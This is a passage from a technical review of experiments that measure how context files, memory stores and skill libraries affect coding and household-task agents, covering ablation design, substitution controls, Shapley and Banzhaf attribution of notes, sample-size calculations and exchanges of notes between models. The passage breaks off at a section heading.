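Khatri's study is smaller but repeats each task. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent ran each task three times in each of three arms, for 288 scored runs. One arm had no context file, another had the repository's own AGENTS.md in the prompt, and the third had a wiki that the agent could open when it wanted. The wiki held the same text as AGENTS.md for one repository, but for the other two it was an automatically generated document 10 to 18 times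 as long. For those two, the third arm therefore changed both the content of the notes and how the agent received them.

| Agent | No file | AGENTS.md in the prompt | Wiki on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 24 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 30 of 51 | 29 of 51 | 27 of 51 |

Success rates hardly changed, but most tasks left little room for change because the agent either always passed or always failed them. Khatri had added four borderline tasks, which Codex passed only some of the time. On those, it succeeded in 58% of runs without a file and 42% with either kind of context, a difference of two runs out of twelve per arm. Which tasks are borderline also depends on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one of them. An experimenter who picks borderline tasks for one agent may therefore learn little about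 another.

In Khatri's simulation, a study with 17 tasks and three runs per task would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% probability would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri concludes that adding tasks helps far more than adding repeats, and that repeats barely help. The claim that repeats barely help looks too strong, because going from three runs per task to ten in the same simulation raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

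To see why the files didn't help, Khatri read the attempts that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent wrote code that retried after a failure instead of refreshing the login token before it expired. In another, it found the relevant rule in the code but applied it incorrectly. Neither failure seems to come from a missing fact that a context file would supply. Khatri then reran two near misses in all three arms with both agents, and in 36 runs the context never turned a failing task into a passing one. This is evidence about those two tasks, but two are too few to show that context files never supply a missing fact.

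One file did seem to change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md in the opshin repository warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text as a wiki. It also finished about 24% sooner with the file. The result comes from five tasks (p = 0.125), Khatri found it only after looking for an explanation, and Codex showed no such change. If the effect is real, the note adds value only when the score counts time as well as passing solutions.

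The evidence on resource use is also mixed. Khatri cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which context files reduced running time and output tokens. Khatri suggests that studies may disagree because they used different families of agents, and describes Gloaguen and colleagues' study as one of Claude-family agents. But three of the four agents in that study ran on models from OpenAI or Alibaba, so this explanation needs more support.

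### Removing notes from a model that trained with them

The coding agents in these studies had fixed weights. Where a model trains while it builds its store, there are two ways to remove the notes, and they answer different questions. Write V_A for the success of a model that trained with a store S, and V_B for that of a model that trained in the same way without one. Removing the notes at reading compares V_A(S) with V_A(∅). Removing them at training compares V_A(S) with V_B(∅). The two are related by

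V_A(S) − V_B(∅) = [V_A(S) − V_A(∅)] + [V_A(∅) − V_B(∅)]

The second bracket is the store's lasting effect on the model's weights. It is negative if the model came to depend on its notes. Suppose that model A scores 95 with its notes and 65 without them, while model B, which was trained without a store and had to learn the same things in its weights, scores 80. Removing model A's notes at reading time lowers its score by 30 points, so the notes appear to contribute 30 points. But a developer who had never built the store would have lost only 15 points. The other 15 are lost because model A came to depend on its notes.

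The second bracket can also be positive. Notes may help a model find successful strategies during training, which it then keeps in its weights. If model A scored 90 without its notes, removing them at reading would give them a value of only 5 points, although training with them had added 15. We need the comparison at reading to predict what will happen if a deployed agent loses its store, and the comparison at training to decide whether to build the store at all.

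The drop from 97.5% to 80.9% in *Skill1* appears to come from training without the library. Shi and colleagues state that all versions in the comparison share the same base model and training budget. This implies, though they don't say so outright, that they trained one version without a library. If so, the 16.6-point drop is not inflated by taking the library away from a model that had learned to depend on it. The drop also doesn't measure how much the finished library helps the finished model. That requires V_A(∅), the finished model's score without the library, which is not in the ablation table. Measuring it would take one more round of testing and no more training.

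When a model is trained without notes, the size of the gap also depends on how well it was trained. GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld with the same base model and no skill library. Against that baseline, the advantage of *Skill1* shrinks from 16.6 points to 6.7. Shi and colleagues took the GiGPO figure from the GiGPO paper, so the two systems may differ in more than the library. Still, a better training method seems able to recover much of the gain first attributed to the library. The library's effect also varies widely between tasks. Without it, success fell from 99.2% to 70.7% on heating tasks but only from 97.3% to 94.9% on cleaning tasks.

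*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model and its library change together, and reports 95.3% success on ALFWorld. The system adds a skill after a failure, attaches testable criteria to each skill, and revises the criteria when they don't match the outcome of a task. The 95.3% reflects the combined effect of the model and the library. To isolate what the changes to the library added, one would hold the trained model fixed and replace its final library with the one it started from. This changes only what the model reads, and it may favour the final library because the model learned to act with those skills in its prompt. If the starting library is already useful, the comparison also leaves out whatever that library contributes.

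Before accepting a revised skill, the system checks that the new criteria predict success and failure in stored trajectories at least as well as the old criteria did. This takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to repeat any task, but it doesn't test whether reading the skill improves future outcomes.

### Replacing the content

Removing a note usually removes more than its content. When the model in *Skill1* selects a skill, the prompt gains the skill, a heading and a warning that past lessons may be outdated and must match the current observation. A run without a skill also lacks this warning, which might help by itself. The presence of a file can also change what an agent does. Gloaguen and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 mini ran several commands to find the context file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although its text was already in the prompt. It did this only when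 a context file existed.

Content substitution separates these effects by leaving the memory mechanism in place and changing the text that it delivers. If S′ is the replacement text, then

V(S) − V(∅) = [V(S) − V(S′)] + [V(S′) − V(∅)]

The first bracket is the effect of the original content compared with the replacement. The second is the effect of having the replacement at all. Both depend on the choice of S′, and each common choice has a weakness.

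| Replacement | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blank notes | The memory step, headings and surrounding instructions | The prompt is shorter, and the agent may react to the gap |
| Notes shuffled between tasks | Length, style and vocabulary | A note meant for another task can mislead |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Length | The agent may see that it is irrelevant and ignore it |

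Shuffling can also miss content that helps on every task. If every note in a store gives the same general advice, such as rereading the task before finishing, each task still receives that advice after the shuffle, so the score stays the same even if the advice is useful. A shuffled control therefore tests whether notes help the particular tasks that retrieval matches them to.

Pu and colleagues ran two such controls with gpt-oss-120b. In one, the system retrieved records at random. In the other, it supplied records from a different situation. The table gives changes in score relative to retrieving nothing, for the ReAct agent and Reflexion.

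| Records offered | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Shuffled between situations | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Matched to the situation | +18.5 | +8.2 |

Almost none of the gain remains when the records don't fit the situation, so very little of it comes from having a plausible correction in the prompt or from the selection step around it. The mismatched records were real, and a checker had confirmed them on their original tasks, so a correction can be true and still be useless in the situation where the system retrieves it.

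The shuffled row also shows why the choice of replacement matters. For ReAct, matched records beat shuffled ones by 19.6 points and beat no records by 18.5. The extra 1.1 points measure the harm from misplaced records, not the usefulness of matched ones. This effect is small here, but it could be large for an agent that follows its notes closely.

Pu and colleagues also counted how often a record changed the agent's action. Shuffled records changed it 0.21 times per record retrieved, and 0.17 of those changes were harmful. Matched records changed it 0.29 times, with 0.03 harmful. The shuffled records influenced the agent fairly often even though the average score barely fell, so a level score after substitution does not show that the agent ignored the text.

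Substitution can also target one part of a note. Each COUNTERMEM record has a field stating the condition under which its correction applies. When Pu and colleagues removed this field, acting on a chosen record made the outcome worse more often. On tasks that looked like the original but for which the correction was wrong, the rate almost tripled, from 11.8% to 34.2%. The rise on ordinary tasks was much smaller, from 4.2% to 6.1%. The retrieval step uses the field to reject records, and the model uses it to determine when to apply the correction. The experiment removed the field from both places at once, so we can't tell which use prevented the harm.

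An experimenter who can copy the environment can measure the notes' effect more precisely by forking a run. The agent works until it is about to read its notes, then one copy of the run continues with the original text and others continue with replacements. All copies share the same earlier steps, so chance events in those steps can't cause a difference between them. The comparison covers only what happens after the fork. If the agent wrote the notes earlier in the same long task, the comparison also measures how much the agent relies on them to keep track of that task, which may be quite different from their value on later tasks.

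None of these comparisons shows by itself that the agent used the fact recorded in a note. Suppose, in the invoice example, that we replace "The export tool writes dates with the day first" with an unrelated sentence and the score falls from 70 to 50. The agent may have relied on the stated date format, or the mention of dates may have prompted it to look at the file and find the format there. To distinguish these explanations, we can change only the fact, replacing "day first" with "month first" in the original note. An agent that relies on the note will now misread the dates, while one that only needed a reminder will look at the file and still score about 70. Researchers use the term "experience faithfulness" to mean that an agent's decisions depend on the content of the experience it receives.

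An agent's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence. In a case study from *Skill1*, an agent that has to heat a plate retrieves a skill recording that a microwave worked where the stove burners had not. It then picks the microwave and cites past reflections as the reason. But a microwave is an obvious way to heat a plate, and *Skill1* compares the run with a different trained agent, not with the same model given an altered skill. If the agent had still picked the microwave when the skill recommended the stove burners, the citation would have had little to do with the choice.

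## Randomized experiments on individual notes and groups of notes

Removing a whole store shows whether its notes help on balance, but a developer who wants to improve the store also needs to know which notes to keep. The obvious experiment is leave-one-out, which removes one note, keeps all the others and compares the scores. If M is the full set of notes in the prompt, the leave-one-out effect of note i is

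dᵢ = V(M) − V(M ∖ {i})

This correctly predicts the effect of deleting only note i. It doesn't reliably show which notes are good or bad, because another note may have the same effect.

### Redundant notes

Suppose two notes in the invoice agent's store both give the wrong date format. The agent succeeds on 70% of tasks when neither note is in its prompt, and on 50% when either or both are. Removing one note leaves the other in place, so success stays at 50% and the leave-one-out effect of each note is zero. A developer who relied on this test would keep both notes, even though removing both would raise success by 20 percentage points.

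Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) state the problem generally in *MeClear*. If two notes cause the same harm Δ, and having both is no worse than having one, then each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a note over all the orders in which the notes can be added, is −Δ/2 for each. This is because the first note added causes the whole loss, the second adds nothing, and each note comes first in half of the orders. With r such notes, each has a Shapley value of −Δ/r and a leave-one-out effect of zero.

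For a prompt with K notes, the Shapley value of note i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other notes. The first factor is the share of orders in which exactly the notes in S come before note i, and the second is what note i adds at that point. The values of all K notes add up to V(M) − V(∅), the total effect of the notes.

The Banzhaf value gives every set S the same weight:

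θᵢ = (1 / 2ᴷ⁻¹) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

The Banzhaf value is what note i adds on average when a fair coin decides whether each other note is in the prompt. In the invoice example, adding one of the wrong notes lowers the score by 20 points if the other is absent and has no effect if it is present. Its Banzhaf value is therefore −10, the same as its Shapley value. The two measures differ when there are more than two copies. With five equally harmful copies, adding one lowers the score by Δ only if the other four are all absent, which happens one time in 16. Its Banzhaf value is therefore −Δ/16, compared with a Shapley value of −Δ/5. An experiment that estimates Banzhaf values could miss harm that is spread over many near-copies, unless it groups them first.

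Yang, Sun and colleagues tested how much this matters by planting false records among the five that an agent retrieved from LoCoMo conversations. The agent ran on Kimi-k2.6, and another model judged its answers. In 285 of the 745 cases, two planted records supported the same mistake. In one of these, the agent had to say in which month John was in Italy. The right answer was December 2023, but two differently worded planted records gave January. The agent scored 1.00 without the false records and 0.50 with either or both. Leave-one-out therefore identified neither record as harmful, because removing just one did not change the score.

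Across the 285 redundant cases, removing the records that leave-one-out identified as harmful restored a correct answer only 6.3% of the time. Removing those with negative estimated Shapley values, after checking that the removal helped, restored it 68.4% of the time. With a single false record, the difference was small (87.2% against 89.6%). These cases favour the Shapley method because the experimenters built them to contain redundant faults, and they don't show how common such faults are in real stores. The method also requires checking whether the answers to many versions of the same prompt are correct, which is easy on a benchmark but much harder on a live task with no known answer.

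Computing exact Shapley values soon becomes impractical because it requires testing every subset of the notes. Five notes have 32 subsets, but a playbook of 100 lessons has about 10³⁰. Yang, Sun and colleagues therefore sample 16 random orders. In the case about Italy, this gave the two false records values of −0.094 and −0.219, whereas the theorem predicts −0.25 for each. Part of the difference is probably sampling error. Part may arise because the agent would have failed anyway in orders where the record with the correct date comes late, so adding a false record made no difference. Their worst-case error bound would require about 4,200 orders to guarantee estimates within 0.05 for five notes at 95% confidence. Sixteen orders can be enough to show whether a large effect is positive or negative, but they are too few to measure a small effect.

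### Randomized Block Curation

Pham and colleagues estimate Banzhaf values for groups of lessons with a method they call Randomized Block Curation, which they apply to playbooks written by ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet. The method starts once the playbook is complete. It requires a set of practice tasks separate from both the tasks that produced the lessons and the tasks used for the final evaluation.

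An embedding model converts each lesson into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to sort the lessons into eight blocks on related topics. Pham and colleagues measure the effect of whole blocks because a single lesson rarely changes the success rate by more than the noise in a few hundred episodes. Clustering should also put near-copies in the same block, which reduces the risk of overlooking harm from a lesson that appears more than once.

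The agent then attempts the practice tasks. In every episode, each block has a 50% chance of being in the prompt, independently of the task and the other blocks. On AppWorld, one round has 684 episodes on 57 tasks.

This randomization is what makes a simple comparison informative. Let T be the set of other blocks that happen to be in the prompt. The coin flip for block j has no influence on T, so each of the 128 possible sets is equally likely whether block j is in or out. It follows that

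E[y | j in] = average over T of V(T ∪ {j})

E[y | j out] = average over T of V(T)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the average of V(T ∪ {j}) − V(T), which is the Banzhaf value of block j. This holds however the blocks interact. For example, a block that adds g points only when one particular other block is present has a value of g/2. Random inclusion also avoids both of the main problems with usage logs, because it makes a lesson's presence independent of task difficulty and varies the number of blocks in the prompt.

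Chance can still put a block in the prompt more often on easy tasks than on hard ones. To correct for this, Pham and colleagues fit a regression:

yᵢ = α(xᵢ) + Σⱼ zᵢⱼθⱼ + error

Here yᵢ is the score in episode i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if block j was in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The intercept α(xᵢ) is a separate baseline for each task, so the regression compares episodes of the same task with each other. A small penalty on large values of θ shrinks all the estimates by about the same factor, which keeps their signs and, in most cases, their order.

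Every episode provides evidence about all eight blocks. With n episodes and a within-task variance of σ², the variance of each estimate is about 4σ²/n. Leaving out one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many episodes for the same precision, because most episodes would then provide evidence about only one block.

To curate the playbook, the method keeps blocks with positive estimates, starting with the best, until the text reaches 40% of the original length. It does this for three playbooks that the agent wrote from the same training tasks in different orders. It then runs fresh practice episodes with seven candidates (the three curated playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook) and uses whichever scores best. The episodes have to be fresh because a block can look helpful by luck, and scoring the curated playbook on the same episodes would count that luck again. The method includes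 the whole playbooks in case lessons help only in combination.

### What the experiments found

Pham and colleagues used three open-weight models (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B) and three benchmarks (AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a described product). On AppWorld, ACE learned either from whether each task passed or from the results of individual tests. The table shows four of the eleven ACE settings. For each of the three playbooks, it gives the score with the whole text, then the score after curation.

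| Setting | No playbook | First playbook | Second playbook | Third playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, AppWorld, pass/fail feedback | 78.4 | 31.2 → 81.0 | 17.7 → 70.2 | 8.7 → 77.6 |
| 27B, AppWorld, individual test results | 78.4 | 82.5 → 84.3 | 58.9 → 80.4 | 30.0 → 80.8 |
| 27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5 → 95.3 | 93.8 → 84.6 | 77.9 → 77.9 |
| 9B, WebShop | 43.8 | 24.3 → 45.9 | 34.5 → 31.6 | 38.3 → 49.6 |

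In the second row, the same model wrote all three playbooks from the same tasks. Only the order of the tasks and the random choices in the model's output differed, yet one playbook raised success by 4.1 points and another lowered it by 48.4. Re-evaluating an unchanged playbook changed its score by at most 5.0 points, so noise in the evaluation can't explain the gap. One successful playbook is therefore weak evidence that the system that wrote it is reliable. The 69.6-point drop came from the third playbook in the first row.

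The first row also contains the rule that told the agent to always supply an answer when ending an AppWorld task. The rule was in a block of 14 lessons, and the regression estimated the block's effect at −31.8 points. Without adjusting for the task, success was 25.0% with the block and 53.9% without it. The rule received 123 helpful tags because every task ends with the call it describes, so it was tagged in every kind of episode, and the model never compared these with episodes without the rule. When the model could see which tests had failed, it wrote no such rule, although two of its three playbooks were still harmful.

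The agent's tags only weakly predicted the measured effects, with a rank correlation of 0.21 over 81 blocks. In three of the four settings where the first playbook did harm, keeping the lessons with the best tags still left a harmful playbook. The tags were sometimes right, though. The 9B model tagged the lessons in one of its harmful AppWorld blocks as harmful 920 times and as helpful 271 times. Replacing measured success with a model's judgement of whether the agent had reached its goal didn't work either. On AppWorld with pass/fail feedback, playbooks curated from those judgements failed for both Qwen models with every judging prompt Pham and colleagues tried.

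Over all 19 settings, Randomized Block Curation averaged 66.9, compared with 55.5 for whole playbooks and 54.1 for no playbook. These results support measuring what notes contribute, but they don't show that measuring individual blocks is what helped. A better test of that is a comparison with a simpler method that tries the three whole playbooks and no playbook on practice tasks, then uses the best.

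| Method | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All 19 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Playbook cut by the system's own judgement | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| One playbook, curated by measured effects | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Best of three whole playbooks or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Full Randomized Block Curation | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

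The full method gained 11.4 points over using a whole playbook without selection, and choosing among whole playbooks accounted for 10.9 of those points. Measuring the blocks added half a point on average. It added nothing on Dynamic Cheatsheet, where the full method chose a whole playbook in seven of the eight settings. Dynamic Cheatsheet's lessons may be harder to separate because it rewrites them all together.

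The full method also uses more tokens to write and test playbooks. On ACE, it used about 1,160 million tokens per setting, compared with 814 million for the simpler method of choosing among three whole playbooks. With two playbooks and 778 million tokens, the full method scored 65.7, about the same as the simpler method's 66.1. The full method saves tokens later because the agent reads a shorter playbook on every task.

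Measuring blocks seems more worthwhile when playbooks grow long. ACE never deletes a lesson, so its playbooks grow as it runs, and Pham and colleagues let it run for up to ten passes over the training tasks in nine settings. The full method then beat choosing among whole playbooks by 3.1 points on average. For the 27B model on AppWorld with individual test results, choosing among whole playbooks did no better than using no playbook, at 78.4, while the full method found enough useful blocks to reach 84.9.

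Blocks with positive estimates don't always make a good playbook together. For Gemma on ALFWorld, keeping every such block gave 75.9, compared with 83.1 when the method stopped at 40% of the text. Combining lessons from different playbooks also worked badly in a pilot with the 9B model on AppWorld. The best whole playbook scored 31.6, but a curated pool that included its lessons scored 7.9, slightly worse than no notes. A block's Banzhaf value averages over prompts that contain about half of the other blocks, while the final playbook is one particular combination.

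With 171 practice episodes per candidate on AppWorld, Pham and colleagues can prove only that the candidate their method chooses is within about 26 points of the best one, at 95% confidence. In practice, with ACE, the method's choice never scored more than 0.8 points below using no playbook. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, it scored as much as 7.1 points below, apparently because AppWorld's practice tasks differ from its evaluation tasks. These results come from one preprint, which tested no closed models and has not been independently replicated.

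### Notes that retrieval never selects

In a playbook, a coin flip can put any block in front of the agent. A system with retrieval is harder to test, because removing a note from the store changes nothing if the search would never have selected it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this by splitting a note's value for a particular question into two factors:

U = P(retrieved) × U_R

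U is what the agent gains from having the note in the store, and U_R is what it gains from seeing the note in its prompt in place of another. If the search never retrieves the note, U is zero whatever U_R is. Experiments that add notes to the store or remove them then can't distinguish this note from a useless one, however many times we repeat the experiments.

This zero means that deleting the note does no harm as long as the search stays the same and similar questions come up. But if the developer later improves the search, the deleted note might have been valuable. A developer who wants to know whether a note is good, rather than whether the current system uses it, needs U_R.

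Behnam and Wang estimate U_R by randomizing part of retrieval. The prompt has six places for notes. The search fills most of them as usual, but the system reserves a fixed number for notes drawn at random from a pool of about 32 to 36. In their example, two reserved places over 90 episodes give 180 random placements for 32 notes. The system distributes these evenly, so every note gets five or six. Independent random draws would have given about a third of the notes fewer than five. Because the experimenters know each note's chance of selection, they can compare the average scores of episodes with and without a note and don't need to guess why the search selected it.

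The main tests of the method used LongMemEval and LoCoMo, with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both benchmarks identify the stored passages that a question requires, so one can check how often retrieval misses them. The search never retrieved 54% of the required memories on a subset of LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo. Random removal from the store left the retrieved set unchanged 52.2% of the time, so about half of those removals tested nothing.

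Behnam and Wang judged the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen required memory gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen memory that isn't required. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Randomizing the store gave an AUC of 0.54, and randomizing retrieval gave 0.66. The two methods were almost equal on memories that the search retrieved, so the improvement came from memories that the search missed.

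An AUC of 0.66 is still modest, probably in part because the samples are small. If outcomes are scored as right or wrong, the measured success rate for a note shown five or six times has a standard error of up to about 22 percentage points. The estimates were also worse than simple rules for choosing which memories to delete. Deletions based on the estimates removed required memories at 0.68 times the rate expected by chance, compared with at most 0.11 times the chance rate for heuristic rules that don't estimate value.

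Developers must also decide which notes to include in the pool. In these experiments, the experimenters used the benchmark's labels to include the memories relevant to the questions, but a real developer has no such labels. Behnam and Wang tried three practical rules for choosing the pool, which found almost none of the memories that mattered. Testing the entire store avoids the choice, but the number of episodes required grows in proportion to the number of notes.

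Even a good estimate of U_R may not show which notes to keep. On LoCoMo, estimates made separately for each question reached an AUC of 0.78 on that question, compared with 0.58 when the estimates were averaged over questions. Behnam and Wang also used estimates from one half of the questions to predict how much each memory would contribute on the other half, and none of their ways of combining them achieved a correlation above 0.10. Most of these memories matter for very few questions, often one in thirty. Averaging over questions therefore makes a useful memory look nearly worthless, and taking its best result makes almost every memory look useful. Behnam and Wang do not claim to have solved retention. The memories in these tests were mostly facts from dialogues, so the finding may not extend to general lessons, which an agent can apply to many tasks.

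### How often a single note changes the outcome

Two studies tested memories one at a time, and most of their comparisons showed no effect. *MemCredit* compares single decisions with and without a memory, and 86.9% of its 1,041 comparisons on ALFWorld showed no measurable change. The average effect across all comparisons was +0.054, so the rest must have averaged about +0.4. Memories mattered more after a failure, with an average effect of 0.176 compared with 0.029 at other times. A memory's similarity to the current situation had almost no correlation with its effect (ρ = −0.011). These memories came from earlier in the same task, such as an observation or a failed action, so they may behave differently from lessons carried over from previous tasks.

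In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 60 memories carried over from earlier episodes, each a record of a web page that an agent had visited. The model gpt-oss-120b answered a later question with and without the record, while four unrelated records stayed in the prompt both times. Of the 1,157 pairings of a memory with a question, 84.8% showed exactly zero effect.

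Many of those zeros are weak evidence about the memory, because when the model fails a question both with and without a record, the record may have had no bearing on that question. When Yang, Yan and colleagues paired memories with questions from the same domain without checking whether they were relevant, the model failed both times in about 80% of pairings. They therefore separated out the pairings in which the record contained the answer. In those, the record turned a wrong answer into a right one 36.0% of the time, compared with 6.8% for similar questions whose answers it did not contain. The average advantage per memory was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.46. On two coding benchmarks, they found no measurable effect even from full records.

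The form of the memory mattered too. The same model rewrote each visit as a summary or as a structured record with fields such as "action", "outcome" and "lesson", without knowing the later questions. The advantage of relevant memories over irrelevant ones was 0.32 for the original text, 0.06 for summaries and −0.05 for structured records, and only the first was distinguishable from zero. Most summaries had left out the fact the question asked for. An agent's notes are usually closer to the summaries than to the original text, so notes meant to preserve facts may lose them in the same way. The result is less informative about notes that give general advice, since every question asked for a fact.

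Some of the non-zero results were also unreliable. Moving a memory to a different position in the prompt changed about 10% of the labels (helped, hurt or unchanged). Repeated runs in the same session agreed perfectly, but when Yang, Yan and colleagues resent 1,124 no-memory requests a day later, 82 of the scores changed. An experimenter should therefore run the requests with and without the note in the same session, vary the note's position, and not count identical repeats as independent evidence.

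### How many episodes are needed

Small effects require large experiments. In the design that Pham and colleagues use, the number of episodes needed to detect an effect of size δ is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × 4σ² / δ²

The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The worst-case numbers below use σ² = 0.25, the maximum for pass-or-fail outcomes.

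| True effect on success | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 200 |
| 10 points | 780 |
| 5 points | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 78,000 |

The 684 episodes in an AppWorld practice round are therefore enough to detect block effects of about 11 points, or somewhat smaller ones if outcomes vary less within each task. They are far too few to measure the effect of a lesson that adds one point. If ten lessons in a block each add one point, measuring the block takes a hundredth of the episodes needed to measure one of those lessons alone. But this gives only the total effect, so a harmful lesson in a helpful block can go unnoticed.

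Measuring a single note takes fewer runs with matched pairs, one run with the note and one without, than with randomizing many notes at once, because most pairs show no change and so add little noise. If a note changes the outcome on 13% of tasks and raises the success rate by five percentage points overall, detecting its effect would take about 400 pairs, or 800 runs. But testing 100 such notes separately would take 80,000 runs, while about 3,100 randomized episodes would provide evidence on all 100 at once.

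Deciding which notes to keep can require less precision than estimating each note's value. When Pham and colleagues used a quarter of their practice episodes, the curated playbooks still improved results by 8.9 points over using no playbook, compared with 10.8 points when they used all of the episodes. The largest effects account for most of the gain, and they are the easiest to detect.

A developer can also save runs by choosing which combinations to test. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *UPLIFTMEM*, train a model to predict how much a whole set of memories will improve on no memory, then run extra tests where the result is most likely to change which set the system would choose. Let μ be the predicted difference between two sets, and s the amount of uncertainty that the test could resolve. The expected benefit of the test is

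s × ψ(|μ|/s), where ψ(t) = φ(t) − tΦ(−t)

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. When s is 0.1, the test is worth 0.04 if the two sets appear equally good, but less than 0.001 if one set already leads by 0.2, because the result would then rarely change the choice.

On a benchmark of when to use memory, this selection improved decision accuracy over random testing by 10.6 points with Qwen3-4B and 13.9 points with Qwen3-8B, for the same number of tests. Scoring whole sets also beat scoring each memory independently by about nine points with both models. But because combinations no longer have an equal chance of being tested, a simple difference in means isn't an unbiased estimate of a note's Banzhaf value. The estimates depend on the prediction model being roughly right, whereas Randomized Block Curation doesn't need this assumption because it uses coin flips.

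## Giving the notes to a different reader

In most of the experiments so far, the same model wrote and read the notes. A gain in that case shows that the notes help that model, but not why. The notes may contain information that any competent model could use, or they may help only a reader that shares the writer's habits or training. Giving the same notes to another model helps to separate these explanations.

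### A grid of writers and readers

Suppose several models each build a store from the same tasks. We freeze the stores and have every model attempt the test tasks with each of them. The results form a grid, with a row for each writer and a column for each reader. If V_r(S_w) is the success of reader r with the notes of writer w, each cell contains

V_r(S_w) − V_r(∅)

Each reader needs its own baseline score without notes because models differ in ability. A strong model might score 80 with another model's notes, and a weak model might score 40. If the strong model scores 82 without notes and the weak model scores 25, only the weak model has gained from them.

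On the diagonal of the grid, each model reads its own notes. Comparing V_r(S_w) with V_r(S_r) shows what the reader gains or loses by inheriting notes instead of writing them. Inherited notes can be better than no notes and still worse than the reader's own, so a full test compares them with both.

Retrieval can complicate the grid. If the reader writes its own search queries, changing the reader also changes which notes it retrieves. To compare how two models use the same text, the experimenter has to give both the same notes.

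The reader on the diagonal should be a fresh copy of the writer, with the same weights but none of the conversation that produced the notes. This tests whether the text makes sense without that conversation. *MemFolder* (2026), a method for compressing memories, includes a similar check, where a "blind reader" must recover the required facts from the compressed note alone. In one example, the blind reader recovered three facts from a 19-token note but missed a fourth, that the user appreciates the support of those close to them. After two rounds of editing, a 21-token version passed. The failing and passing versions both contained the line "appreciate.support.close", so whether a terse note works may depend on the text around it, or on chance.

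A fresh copy has the same weights, so it can't reveal a convention built into them. A different model, particularly one from another developer, is a better test.

The risk of a private convention is greatest when the writer and reader are trained together. Suppose training leads the writer in the invoice example to store only "D1", and leads the reader to convert the dates whenever it sees "D1". The pair would score well, but no other model could tell what the note means. Memory-R1 trains both its writer and its reader, and *SAGE* (2026) trains a memory writer on feedback from the reader. Such training could produce a private convention, though this doesn't show that either system has one. For such a pair, the grid should include an outside reader using the trained writer's notes, and the trained reader using notes from an outside writer.

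### Exchanging notes between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models exchanged their stored notes. The agents worked on the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change a database. The agent succeeds at a task if the database ends in the correct state. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 documents, which the agent could search in every condition, including the one without memory.

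To build its store, each model attempted all 97 tasks four times. It wrote a rule after each attempt, based on its own actions if it had succeeded or on the verified sequence of actions, which it was then given, if it had failed. Tablan and colleagues then froze both stores and had each model attempt every task four times with access to the other's notes. The table gives the average success rate per attempt.

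| Reader | No notes | Own notes, while building the store | Other model's frozen notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.064 | 0.170 | 0.289 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.248 | 0.397 | 0.314 |

Mistral gained 22.4 points from Sonnet's notes (95% interval 16.0 to 28.9), and Sonnet, the stronger model, gained 6.6 points from Mistral's (95% interval 1.8 to 11.9).

The middle column understates what a model's own notes can do, because it averages over all four attempts and the first attempts began with an empty store. This makes Mistral appear to do far better with Sonnet's notes than with its own. By the fourth attempt, Mistral solved 23 of the 97 tasks with its own notes (0.237) and Sonnet solved 48 (0.495). By this measure, Mistral did only somewhat better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, while Sonnet did much worse with Mistral's. Tablan and colleagues did not test each model with its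 own frozen store, which would be a fairer comparison.

They attribute the difference between the two directions to how much useful material each store contained for the other model. While building its store, Sonnet solved 49 of the tasks that Mistral never solved without notes, whereas Mistral solved only seven of the tasks that Sonnet never solved. Each model succeeded in 31% to 32% of attempts at those tasks when given the other's notes, although Sonnet's figure comes from just seven tasks and has an interval from 5% to 63%.

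This explanation is incomplete, because a model also wrote a rule when it failed a task. So Mistral's store should contain verified actions for many tasks that Mistral never solved. The task-by-task results include ten tasks that Mistral never solved while building the store and Sonnet never solved without notes, but that Sonnet solved at least once with Mistral's notes. Some of these successes may be luck, but Sonnet solved three of the ten tasks in at least two of its four attempts. The smaller gain from Mistral's notes may partly reflect how well Mistral wrote its rules.

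The exchange is good evidence that a different model can find and follow these notes, but much weaker evidence that they contain general knowledge, because the readers faced the same 97 tasks that the notes came from. After a failure, the software also saved a rule only if it contained the decisive details of the verified solution word for word. Any capable model can follow a copied answer, so transfer between models doesn't show that the stores do more than cache answers, though Tablan and colleagues cite it as part of their argument that they do. Each condition ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues were testing their own company's memory product, Spark.

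### Smaller gains in other exchanges
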